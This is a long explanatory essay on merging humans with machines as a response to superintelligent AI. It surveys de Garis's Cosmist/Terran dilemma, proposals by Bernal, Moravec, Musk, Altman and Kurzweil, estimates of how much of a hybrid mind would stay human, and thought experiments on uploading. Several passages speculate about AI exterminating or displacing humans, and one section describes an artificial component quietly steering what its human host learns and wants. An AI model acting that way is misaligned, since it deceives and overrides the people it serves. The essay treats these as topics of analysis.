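# Merging with machines as a middle path between building godlike AI and human survival

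## The choice between godlike AI and human survival, and the proposal to merge

The merger position is the view that people can become superintelligent by enhancing their brains or moving their minds onto computers, so that nobody has to choose between building machines far more intelligent than people and protecting the human species. Versions of it go back to the 1920s. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of its best-known recent advocates, helped found the AI company OpenAI and recommend merging as a way to live with the kind of machine such companies are trying to build. One doubt about the proposal is that the descendants of a merger might be so unlike people alive now that their existence would not count as the survival of humanity. Another is that competition with pure AI, meaning artificial minds that are neither copies nor extensions of any particular person's brain, might rule out merging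 before anyone could do it.

### De Garis's three camps

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who spent the 1990s trying to build an artificial brain, gave the dilemma its sharpest form. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He predicted that the question of whether to build artilects would dominate this century's politics. He called people in favour Cosmists, after the cosmos (unrelated to the Russian philosophical movement of that name), and people against Terrans, after the Latin word for the earth.

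A human being lives about eighty years in a universe billions of years old, and Cosmists want something to exist that can understand that universe, travel through it and reshape it. De Garis expects many of them to treat the project as a scientist's religion, with artilects as the next step in evolution. He adds that striving is part of human nature, that the robot industry will grow too large to stop, and that the American and Chinese defence ministries cannot risk letting each other get ahead. A Terran could accept these last three points, because they are reasons to expect artilects rather than reasons to want them.

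Terrans fear above all that artilects would come to see people as pests. In a book draft with the same title as the later paper, de Garis (2001) compared humans to mosquitoes, which people swat without a thought even though they are marvels of natural engineering. He expects engineers to evolve artilects by trial and selection, which would make their behaviour too complex to predict, so nobody could rule this outcome out beforehand. Terrans also object that Cosmists would be gambling with other people's lives, and they are repelled by the idea of their own children becoming something alien. Terrans could not win a war against finished artilects, so they have a motive to strike early, and Cosmists, who can foresee this, have a motive to arm. De Garis expects such a war to kill billions, an estimate he reached by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.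 That is very little evidence, but the dilemma would remain even without a war.

De Garis's audiences split roughly evenly when asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. He had expected about one in ten to say yes. He described himself as a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private.

De Garis's ballot offered no third option, and for some time his writing didn't either. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) described only two camps, and the only way out it suggested was to ship the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and live with the consequences. By 2001 he had encountered the proposal to merge with machines and thought it naive, since it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. The 2008 paper called supporters of merging Cyborgs and discussed them in a short section.

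### The argument and its premises

De Garis's Cyborgs would add artilect components to their own brains and gradually become artilects. He gives them two motives. They want to become gods themselves rather than watch machines do so, and they want to remove the basis for the conflict between Cosmists and Terrans. If all humans became artilects, the Cosmists would have their artilects, and no separate human species would remain for the artilects to wipe out.

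De Garis makes this argument in only a few lines, but it depends on six premises, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. *Merging is feasible.* Some technique can raise a human mind to artilect level. Laboratory results and engineering estimates bear on this.
2. *It can happen in time.* The technique arrives before pure AI has moved so far ahead that human choices no longer matter. This is a question about the relative speed of two technologies, and about whether anyone could slow one down or hurry the other along.
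3. *The person survives it.* Whoever goes into the process is still there at the end. A successful upload would insist that it was the same person, and so would a mere replica, so philosophers work on this premise with thought experiments.
4. *The result counts as humanity.* Part of the work here is conceptual, since it depends on what "humanity" means. Part is arithmetic: how much of the thinking in a merged mind would the biological brain do?
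5. *Enough people join.* Surveys of who would accept and who would refuse give some indication.
6. *The merged can hold their own against pure AI.* Measurements of what people add when they work with AI are relevant, as are economic and evolutionary models of competition between the two kinds of mind.

A chain of premises like this is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 26 per cent chance. The premises are not independent (a technique that turned out to be easy would probably also arrive early), so the figure could be higher.

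Not everyone needs all six premises. A Cyborg who simply wants to be a god does not need the premise that the result counts as humanity, or need to care how many others join. Someone who wants humankind to survive as a group could give up the premise of personal survival, because the merged might carry humanity on even if every individual who entered the process had died in it. The version that promises to end the conflict between Cosmists and Terrans is the most demanding, because it would fail if a large group refused to merge.

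### Four routes

Advocates of merging have proposed quite different procedures. Genetic enhancement changes or selects genes, usually a future child's, to raise that child's abilities. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. If such a device linked a brain closely to a powerful computer, the result would be a hybrid, a mind in which biological and artificial components work together, which is how de Garis's Cyborgs start out.

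The remaining two routes are forms of uploading, which means moving a mind to a computer by reproducing how the brain works. In scan-and-copy, a machine records the brain's structure and a computer runs a reproduction of it. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the technical aim as a software model faithful enough to behave, on suitable hardware, in essentially the same way as the original brain. Its builders might not need to understand the brain to copy it. The scan might destroy the original brain, but if it left the brain intact, two people would have a claim to the same life. Gradual replacement avoids this duplication by exchanging small parts of a working brain for artificial ones until none of the original is left.

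The choice of route matters because survival and competitiveness are hard to achieve together. A person with better genes or a modest implant has plainly survived and is plainly human, but would still think with neurons and could hardly compete with an artilect. An upload could in principle run as fast as the hardware allowed, but people doubt whether anyone would survive the procedure. An advocate who uses the implant to defend survival and the upload to defend competitiveness has not shown that any single route delivers both.

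The language of merging has also come to describe collaboration without brain implants. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023) uses "cyborgism" for a research programme in which people work closely with language models, drawing on the models' general abilities while keeping humans in control. Evidence about such partnerships can help show how much people contribute when they work with AI, but it cannot show that a person could become an AI.

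### From Bernal to Altman

The idea of physical merger is older than the electronic computer. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal wrote that humanity could alter itself through genetics or by changing the living body. He thought the genetic way was slow and bound by the limits of flesh and blood, so he preferred surgery. His future human spends sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, occupied with dancing, poetry and love, and then gives it up. Surgeons house the brain in a short cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to instruments and machinery. Brains could later connect to one another electrically, forming compound minds that would outlive their members. Bernal also described gradual replacement. He claimed, without argument, that exchanging an organic brain cell for a synthetic one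 would not break the continuity of consciousness.

Bernal's reasons for merging were death and the body's inefficiency as a support for thought, not competition from a rival machine. He assumed that people would keep artificial life as a servant and not let it evolve freely. He saw a danger in the merger itself, because it might change only part of humanity, perhaps the tenth or so who were scientists and technicians. He thought the scientists' loyalty to their fellow humans and their need to recruit talent from the whole population would be the main forces against a split, but he expected these to weaken with time. The altered might then reduce the numbers of the unaltered in self-defence, or leave for space and keep the earth as a "human zoo". He gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who proposes merging as a way to avoid conflict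 between two species, because in Bernal's account merging creates them.

Three decades later, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a much closer working partnership between people and computers, modelled on the one between fig trees and the insects that pollinate them. He had logged his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. Machines could do that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly".

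But Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and presented symbiosis as the stage before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much militarily significant thinking by themselves. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". On this view, a division of labour between people and machines lasts only while people have something to contribute, which is the weak point of any merger that leaves human abilities unchanged.

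The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to remove that weakness by replacing the human half. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), starts from the prospect of a long, humiliating life spent listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He argued that genetic engineering would not help, because neurons switch less than a thousand times a second and were unlikely to reach the speed of computer components. Transplanting the brain into a robot body would keep the brain's limits. So he imagined a robot surgeon who scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that imitates it, and lets the patient switch between tissue and program with a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the whole mind is running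 on a computer.

Moravec wanted to give a person all the advantages of the machines "without loss of personal identity". But in his own account, the uploaded mind runs a thousand times faster, rewrites its capacity for boredom, copies itself, and trades memories with others until it remembers mostly other people's experiences. Even if the person's identity survives the operation, it is far from clear that it survives the changes that follow.

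Musk turned the argument into one mainly about safety. In 2016 he founded the brain-interface company Neuralink, which has since begun trials in paralysed people, and the next year he explained his reasons in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. His central argument was about bandwidth. He said that a person typing with two thumbs sends information so slowly that a fast AI would have no use for the connection and would carry on by itself. He thought an AI that was separate from people, or "other", was more likely to turn on them. With a fast enough link, he argued, the AI would feel like part of its user, related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system, the older part of the brain that handles hunger and fear. He also argued that billions of people with such extensions would keep one another in check, so that no government or company could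 hold all the power. He rejected genetic enhancement because a child takes twenty years to grow up, and he wanted the interface to arrive before digital superintelligence had advanced too far. At the time he thought people without disabilities might be using one in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027.

His interviewer objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than the brain attached to it. Musk granted that bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". The reasoning has a further gap, because bandwidth governs how quickly signals pass between two systems, not which of them decides what to do. A faster link could give an AI with hostile aims more influence over the person.

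Musk has other reasons that do not depend on AI being hostile. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, a report of a television interview, he compares humanity's prospects with those of the other primates, which a cleverer species pushed into zoos and small patches of jungle. *Wiring the Brain for AI*, a news item about Neuralink, reports that he expects even a benign AI to leave people behind, and that he sees the interface as their "option to go along for the ride".

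Altman, who later co-founded the brain-interface company Merge Labs, put the case in terms closest to de Garis's. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that superhuman AI will come unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concluded that people should want "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being, and that a merge is probably the best case. In the alternative he described, humanity serves as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fades away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Altman thought the merge had already begun, with phones and social media feeds that steer what people do and feel.

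Altman's argument depends largely on what counts as merging. He says it could mean electrodes in the brain, or just everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. But friends remain separate parties with their own interests, so friendship would leave the rivalry he started from unchanged. The argument also assumes that an AI would want dominance. And merging does not guarantee the mutual care he asks for, since humans already belong to a single species and still fight wars with one another.

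De Garis began from the same rivalry and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and would be all the more frightened because they could not tell a Cyborg from a human at a distance. Altman's proposal has no place for people who refuse to merge, and de Garis expected those people to attack before the merger was complete.

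## Calculations of how much of a merged mind would be human

De Garis's main objection to merging is based on a calculation. He argues that if a person added even a speck of artilect circuitry to their brain, almost all of the combined mind's thinking would happen in that speck. Terrans would then have good reason to treat an advanced Cyborg as an artilect.

The human share of a merged mind is the fraction of its information processing that the biological brain performs. If the brain processes B bits a second and the artificial part processes A, the human share is B / (A + B).

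### The grain of sugar

In his 2008 paper, de Garis estimated B at 10¹⁶ bits a second by multiplying three round numbers: about 10¹¹ neurons in the brain, about 10⁴ connections (synapses) per neuron, and at most about 10 bits a second per connection. For A, he imagined a machine that stores one bit on every atom and can flip it in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms, so it could flip 10³⁹ bits a second, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰.

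De Garis had already applied this calculation to Cyborgs in his 2001 draft. Adding a few cubic centimetres of such circuitry inside the head would barely expand the skull, and the brain would then contribute about a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. He called the result an "artilect in human disguise", a human body carrying an artilect's brain. He concluded that even a person injected with one cubic millimetre, which would assemble itself and grow its own connections to the neurons, would still be an artilect.

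A grain of sugar or coarse sand has a volume of about a cubic millimetre and contains roughly 10²⁰ atoms. On de Garis's assumptions, it could flip 10³⁵ bits a second, ten quintillion times his figure for the brain. In *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, de Garis (2012) put the ratio for sand at one quintillion. He argued that transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond human limits, plan for modest improvements when the same technology would swamp everything human in them.

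In Vice's interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis imagined adding a grain of sand, engineered atom by atom, to a newborn's brain, and said that the baby would no longer be human. If he is right, a mother who gave her baby the grain in the hope of a cleverer child would in effect have killed her baby, and would be raising an artilect that looked like it. De Garis thinks the growing child would come to seem alien to its parents even if the implant were invisible.

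His figures vary. In the Vice interview he assumed the atoms switch a thousand times more slowly and put the grain's advantage at "a billion or something", although his assumptions imply ten thousand trillion. The variation doesn't help his opponents much, because even at the lowest figure the brain would do only about a billionth of the processing.

Several readers told de Garis that he had neglected the Cyborgs, and he replied under "Question 2" of the 2001 draft. He wrote that an artilect the size of an asteroid would have 10⁴⁰ components, compared with a human's 10¹⁰ neurons, so a person who gradually became one would differ negligibly from an artilect built from scratch. This comparison understates the brain because it counts single atoms against whole neurons. But elsewhere in the draft he assumed a trillion bits to simulate each neuron, which he thought might be more than necessary,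 and calculated that an asteroid could still hold the equivalent of 10¹⁸ human brains.

He conceded to these readers that it would be useful to distinguish Cyborgs from artilects while artilects were still small and not much more intelligent than people, since the human and artificial parts of a Cyborg might then contribute comparable amounts. He expected the distinction to fade as the artificial part grew.

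If technology progresses as he expects, that period would be short. If the artificial part starts out equal to the brain and doubles every two years, the slower of the rates he quotes for computer chips, the human share would fall from a half to a ninth after six years, below 1 per cent after fourteen, and to about a thousandth after twenty. Someone could instead stop upgrading at the halfway point and keep a human share of one half for life, but they would fall behind everyone who carried on.

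### Missed dates and melting circuits

De Garis wrongly expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but only at a few degrees above absolute zero, and commercial memory chips still use many thousands of atoms for each bit. In a recent interview, summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, he still argued that minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than ours are possible, perhaps through engineering at scales smaller than the atom. The missed date only postpones the problem he describes, though a delay of several decades would be valuable for the merger position.

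A more serious weakness is that raw switching is not intelligence. De Garis accepts this, and noted in 2008 that the best supercomputers already came close to his figure for the brain while remaining far from intelligent by human standards. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) described speed and size as prerequisites for massive intelligence that do not guarantee it. The atoms in an ordinary grain of sugar already vibrate trillions of times a second, but the grain doesn't think. A fair calculation would therefore count only the switching that contributes to thought, and nobody knows what fraction that would be. But for the brain to do half the useful switching in a hybrid with the engineered grain, all but one in ten quintillion of the grain's flips would have to be useless.

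Heat is a firmer constraint. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Ordinary circuits erase information constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

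That is a tiny amount, but de Garis's hand-held machine flips 10³⁹ bits a second. If each flip erased a bit, the machine would give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than ten times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that such a device would explode. His solution was reversible computing, which uses gates with as many outputs as inputs, so that they lose no information. The computer works out an answer, copies it, and runs the calculation backwards to its starting point. This takes about twice as long but in principle generates almost no heat.

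Reversible circuits face practical obstacles. Correcting an error means erasing the record of it, and engineers generally reduce the circuits' losses by running them slowly, which is hard to reconcile with switching in a femtosecond. To run on 20 watts, de Garis's machine could lose no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁸ joules per flip, about a hundred million billion times less than Landauer's minimum for an erasure. No known law of physics forbids this, but nobody has a design that comes anywhere near it.

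A more conservative calculation gives the artificial part 20 watts, roughly what the brain uses, and assumes ordinary circuits that erase a bit at every step. Dividing 20 watts by 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure gives about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This is some 700,000 times de Garis's figure for the brain, so the human share is about 1 in 700,000. That is far larger than a trillionth of a trillionth, but still tiny. Even if de Garis has underestimated the brain a thousandfold, the share rises only to about 1 in 700.

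Real chips are much further from the limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers. Counted at sixteen bits per operation, twenty watts' worth of H100 hardware would process about a twentieth as much as the brain, making the human share about 96 per cent. Counting the switching inside the chip's arithmetic circuits instead, at perhaps a thousand flips per operation, would reduce the human share to about a quarter. The result therefore depends on what one counts as processing, and hardware of this kind falls within the period when, as de Garis conceded, the two parts are comparable.

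This holds only if the artificial part has to share the body's power and cooling. A person with a fast link to a data centre would not face that limit. If that person had sole use of a one-gigawatt data centre full of these chips, the human share would already be below one in two million, again counting sixteen bits per operation.

### Kurzweil's answer

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known advocate of merging, does not dispute that the artificial part would dominate. In *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil (2007) estimated that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would have 100 billion times the computing power needed to simulate the brain. He puts the brain's capacity rather low, at "a mere hundred trillion connections" in Writings by Ray Kurzweil, an online collection, which is a tenth of de Garis's figure.

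| Artificial part | Human share |
|---|---|
| 20 watts of 2022 AI chips | Between a quarter and 96 per cent |
| 20 watts of ordinary circuits at Landauer's limit | 1 in 700,000 |
| One-gigawatt data centre of 2022 AI chips | 1 in 2 million |
| Kurzweil's cubic inch of nanotubes | 1 in 100 billion |
| De Garis's grain of sugar or sand | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| De Garis's few cubic centimetres | 1 in 10²³ |

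In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast that by the end of this century the non-biological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind, the same multiple that de Garis uses. Yet Kurzweil regards the result as human, because he thinks our species is distinguished by its drive to go beyond its limits, and a mind that keeps extending itself would still be following that drive.

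Kurzweil's definition of being human is too broad. An artilect with no human ancestor would qualify as long as it wanted to improve itself, and a Terran content with an ordinary life would seem a poor example of a human being. Cosmists could adopt the definition without changing any of their plans.

His account of how the change would happen gives him better support. In *We Are Becoming Cyborgs*, from Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he expects implants to begin as treatments for disease and disability and then spread to healthy people who want greater abilities. Each addition would join a mind that already had memories, attachments and a character, and would presumably be used to serve them, so no single operation would replace a person with a machine. This argument rests on psychological continuity, and it would be unaffected if the human share of the mind fell to almost nothing.

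Growing up raises a similar difficulty for de Garis. A newborn has almost none of the knowledge, memories and plans of the adult it becomes, but nobody thinks the adult has killed the baby. De Garis could reply that the baby was always going to become an ordinary adult, whereas the grain would turn it into something else. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the kind of mind that results, not on the proportion of the processing that happens in neurons.

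De Garis's own discussion of genetic engineering supports the same conclusion. He imagined parents who chose an IQ of 220 for their child, more than 100 points above their own. He thought that parent and child could barely talk to each other, and that society might not accept children altered too far from the norm. Such a child would think entirely with neurons, so its human share would be 100 per cent. If the child would still be alien, the human share cannot be what makes a Cyborg alien.

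### What the human share measures

Even within an ordinary brain, how much processing a part does is a poor guide to how much of the person it contains. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The few people born without one tend to be clumsy and slow to learn to speak, but they are plainly still whole people.

The measure also gives odd results for uploads. A perfect copy of someone's brain running on a computer, with nothing added, has a human share of zero, because none of its computation happens in a biological brain. However, when a reader suggested transferring human memories and thoughts to machines, de Garis treated the copied brain as the human component and said that Terrans might find such a machine less alien as long as that component dominated. For him, then, the human part is a pattern of thought that need not be made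 of neurons. Someone who accepts this could ask why a well-integrated addition should not become part of the pattern too.

A more promising defence of the hybrid is that its small biological part might set the goals of the large artificial one, as the hypothalamus does for the rest of the brain. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams out of roughly 1,400, but it drives hunger, thirst and sexual desire, which occupy much of the rest of the brain's time. Musk's picture of AI as a further layer on top of the cortex relies on the same idea. At Landauer's limit the brain would be about one part in 700,000 of the hybrid, the same share as a mayor in a city of 700,000 people, and mayors can sometimes decide what their cities do.

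On this defence, the hybrid is human if what it does depends on what the human part wants. One could test this by asking whether the hybrid would act differently, and go on doing so, if the person changed their mind or if a different person's brain were in the same place. If it would carry on much as before, the brain is not in charge, however many bits it processes.

De Garis expects the human part of a merged mind to become a passenger, or worse. He predicts that the artilect inside a Cyborg's head would soon be frustrated by the limits of the human body and would want to replace it with an immortal one that had more senses and could leave the planet. This assumes that the artificial part would have wishes of its own. A memory implant would have none, and the same might be true of a far more powerful addition if its builders could make it work only towards what the human part wanted. Building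 it that way is much the same problem as making a separate AI safe, which merging was supposed to avoid.

Even if the builders succeed and the artificial part has no wishes of its own, the brain would still have to keep up with it. De Garis estimates that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons. At that speed, a machine no more intelligent than a human could do the work of a four-year doctorate in about thirty seconds. While a person spent a minute thinking over an instruction, the machine could do about eight years' worth of work. The person could make the machine wait, but it would then lose most of its advantage, and the biological brain would be a bottleneck in competition with pure AI.

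The person might instead give broad instructions and let the machine work out the rest. People put out information slowly, but a few words can direct an enormous amount of work. Broad instructions would leave most decisions to the machine, though, including many that the person would have cared about. The person would also depend on the machine for nearly everything they knew about how the work was going, and a machine that controls what someone learns can influence what they want next.

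The cortex serves the drives of the hypothalamus but has also found ways around them, which makes the hypothalamus a less encouraging precedent. People eat sweeteners that contain no sugar, and they have sex with contraception. In both cases the larger part of the brain satisfies the drive while defeating the purpose for which it evolved. An artificial part could likewise keep the whole brain contented while pursuing something the person never chose.

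How well someone could resist this would depend partly on when they merged. An adult would start with settled wishes and years of experience by which to judge what the artificial part was doing, and could stop adding to it. De Garis's baby would form its wishes while already merged with a vastly more powerful machine, and would have no earlier self to notice if they had come from the grain.

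## Thought experiments on whether an uploaded or altered person survives

An adult with settled wishes who merges with a machine is better off than de Garis's baby only if that adult survives the merger. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) pointed out that an upload could fail to continue someone's life in two ways. It might not be conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy the new abilities, or it might be conscious but a different person, much as an identical twin is.

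### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers argues that an upload would be conscious if it kept the brain's functional organisation. A description of that organisation lists the brain's parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on signals from outside. A silicon system that matched the brain in enough detail to have the same capacities for behaviour would be its functional duplicate.

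In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagined having his neurons replaced with silicon chips, one at a time, during a basketball game. Each chip receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so he goes on admiring the bright uniforms and complaining of a headache. If the final, all-silicon system feels nothing, experience must have stopped somewhere along the way. If it stopped all at once, replacing a single neuron, or a few molecules inside one, made the difference between vivid experience and none, and no known law of nature contains a jump like that.

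If experience faded instead, there would be a halfway system, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe would see tepid pink where the uniforms are bright red, and hear a distant rumble where the crowd is roaring. But he would work exactly as the original did, so he would still say that the uniforms look bright red, and presumably still believe it. He would be awake and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this much harder to accept than the alternative that the chips preserve experience all the way through.

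In a companion argument, surgeons fit a silicon copy of one small brain region beside the original, with a switch to change between them. If the silicon produced blue experiences where the neurons produced red ones, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, but the person looking at it would notice no change. Chalmers at first thought this argument more powerful than the one about fading, but he now prefers the fading argument, according to Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

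Chalmers doesn't offer either argument as a proof. Both depend on the assumptions that chips could do exactly what neurons do and that a rational, conscious being could not be hugely mistaken about its own experience. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### Blind patients and simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle described a patient who goes blind as doctors implant chips in his brain. The patient wants to cry out to them, but hears his own voice calmly reporting that he sees a red object. Unlike Joe, he is right about what he is experiencing, but he has lost control of what he says.

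Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for this horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when the patient was content, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. A new thought that changed neither would have to occur independently of the brain. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can have beliefs might disagree, but would still have to explain how new beliefs arose in the surviving neurons without those neurons doing anything new.

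Searle also coined the slogan that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Chalmers agrees about storms, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on what a thing is made of and others on how it is organised, and we can't tell from the slogan which kind consciousness is.

Mogensen argues that someone like Joe need never exist, even if the final silicon system feels nothing. Suppose that a conscious experience is the same thing as a brain-wide pattern of activity in living tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold a speck at a time. Halfway through, it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it would be unclear halfway through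 the neuron replacement whether Joe was having his vivid experience of the game, but he would never be having a dull experience and mistaking it for a vivid one.

This reply has two drawbacks. It allows cases in which it is indeterminate whether someone is conscious, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe, although such cases presumably occurred during the evolution from microbes to people. It also requires that no part of experience can disappear while the rest remains. Otherwise the surgeons could begin with the neurons that handle vision, and Joe would be blind without knowing it.

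It may not be absurd for Joe to be so wrong about his own experience, since people with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which also looks like an impairment, and that defining anything with normal functional organisation as healthy doesn't rule this out. Mogensen and Block weaken the argument that the chips would preserve experience, but they give a prospective patient no positive reason to expect that the chips would extinguish it.

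Integrated information theory gives a more definite reason for worry. Its founder, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way a system's physical parts jointly constrain the system's own past and future states. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how much of this constraint disappears when one treats the parts separately. Two machines can therefore behave identically but differ in consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that behave identically when counting coins but have different internal structures. On this theory, a system whose signals never loop back could not be conscious, however intelligently it behaved.

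In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch used the theory to argue that a computer simulating a brain down to its synapses would no more be conscious than a computer simulating a giant star would bend the space around it. The computer is itself a physical system, but each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others, so they suspected that it would break down into many tiny systems with very little Φ each. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a worked example in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure.

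Under IIT, the problem with uploading is how the computer is wired, not that it is made of silicon. Two procedures that Chalmers treats alike could therefore have different results. Replacing neurons with chips that keep the same physical connections might preserve much of the brain's causal structure, but replacing each neuron with a radio link to a program on an ordinary computer would not. Someone who took IIT seriously would want specially built, brain-like hardware, and would have to give up running on whatever machine was fastest.

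The roboticist Murray Shanahan also uses gradual replacement to argue against IIT, in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) gives a similar case, in which a perfect functional substitute replaces the part of Mary's brain responsible for her visual experience. According to IIT, her experience could change without her being able to notice. Supporters of IIT can accept this, because they already deny that function determines experience. But the theory starts from axioms about what experience is like, which people know only by attending to their own experience. If that attention can fail as badly as Mary's would, the axioms look less secure.

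The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, rejects the premise of the thought experiment. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of metabolism, so he argues that a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism, which silicon is ill suited to provide. Chalmers considered the general worry in 1995 and wrote that if silicon can't do what neurons do, there are no silicon duplicates, and his principle about duplicates is untouched. But the principle would then be no help to anyone hoping to upload.

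A more useful reply is that a chip could calculate when the waste would have built up and fire then, without producing any. The copy also doesn't need to be perfect, since people stay conscious even though their brains lose cells and change their chemistry every day. Seth's example is good evidence that copying a neuron takes more than copying its connections, but it doesn't show how inaccurate a copy could be before consciousness was lost.

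Bekkers and Ciaunica go further in *Position*, a January 2026 paper about whether to unplug an AI that begs for its life, and call uploading incoherent. They regard experience as fundamental to reality, and think an individual subject exists only where a living system produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary against decay, a process known as autopoiesis. A program running on a chip does neither. They would accept a silicon system that did both as a new form of life, but not as a container for a mind copied from somewhere else.

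They also predict that as functionally identical chips replaced a patient's neurons, the patient would undergo progressive depersonalisation, in which thoughts feel more and more mechanical or foreign, until only "a speaking automaton" was left. They say that a patient who behaved normally and reported no change after complete replacement would count as evidence against them. But they also expect the patient's behaviour to stay the same throughout. Since reporting is behaviour, the automaton would say that it felt fine. Their theory therefore predicts the same observation that they say would count against it.

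Bekkers and Ciaunica support their view with evidence from artificial limbs. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one person compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". However, these people's prostheses did not work like the limbs they had lost, so unsurprisingly they noticed the difference. Surgery that connects a prosthesis to the patient's own nerves brings performance and brain activity closer to normal. Bekkers and Ciaunica attribute this to the living tissue, but Chalmers could equally attribute it to the restored function.

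Experts disagree widely about machine consciousness. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. In a 2024 survey reported in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, 70 per cent of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI by 2100. An upload would at least be a better candidate for consciousness than a chatbot, because it would copy the organisation of a brain that had experiences, whereas a chatbot learns from text people write.

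Asking the upload whether the original person survived would not settle the question. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, one respondent noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would by definition express that enthusiasm.

### Dave and his copies

Even if an upload is conscious, it could be somebody else. A perfect twin would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as a person, but the person would not survive being killed just because the twin lived on. Being exactly alike is therefore not enough to make two beings the same individual, and philosophers disagree about what else is required.

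On the *biological* view, a person survives only as long as a particular brain or living organism does. On the *psychological* view, survival depends on the right kind of continuity between earlier and later mental states, including memories, intentions and character. On the *closest-continuer* view, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if it is close enough and no other is equally close.

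| View | Scan destroys the brain | Scan spares the brain | Scan destroys the brain and two copies run | Chips replace 1 per cent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dies | Survives as the original | Dies | Dies, at no clear point |
| Psychological | Survives as the upload | Continuous with both | Continuous with both copies | Survives |
| Closest-continuer | Survives as the upload | Survives as the original | Dies, because the copies tie | Survives |

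All three views have awkward results. The biological view gives the simplest answers about scanning but has trouble with gradual replacement. A brain with one artificial neuron is surely still the same brain, and a computer with no neurons surely isn't, but it is hard to say where between them the change happens. The psychological view can't say that the person is both copies, because the copies would then have to be identical to each other, and they could be in different rooms. Its defenders can add a rule that a person survives only if there is no branching. But if continuity with an upload counts in full, that rule implies that a scan that left someone unharmed would end their existence as soon as the upload woke up.

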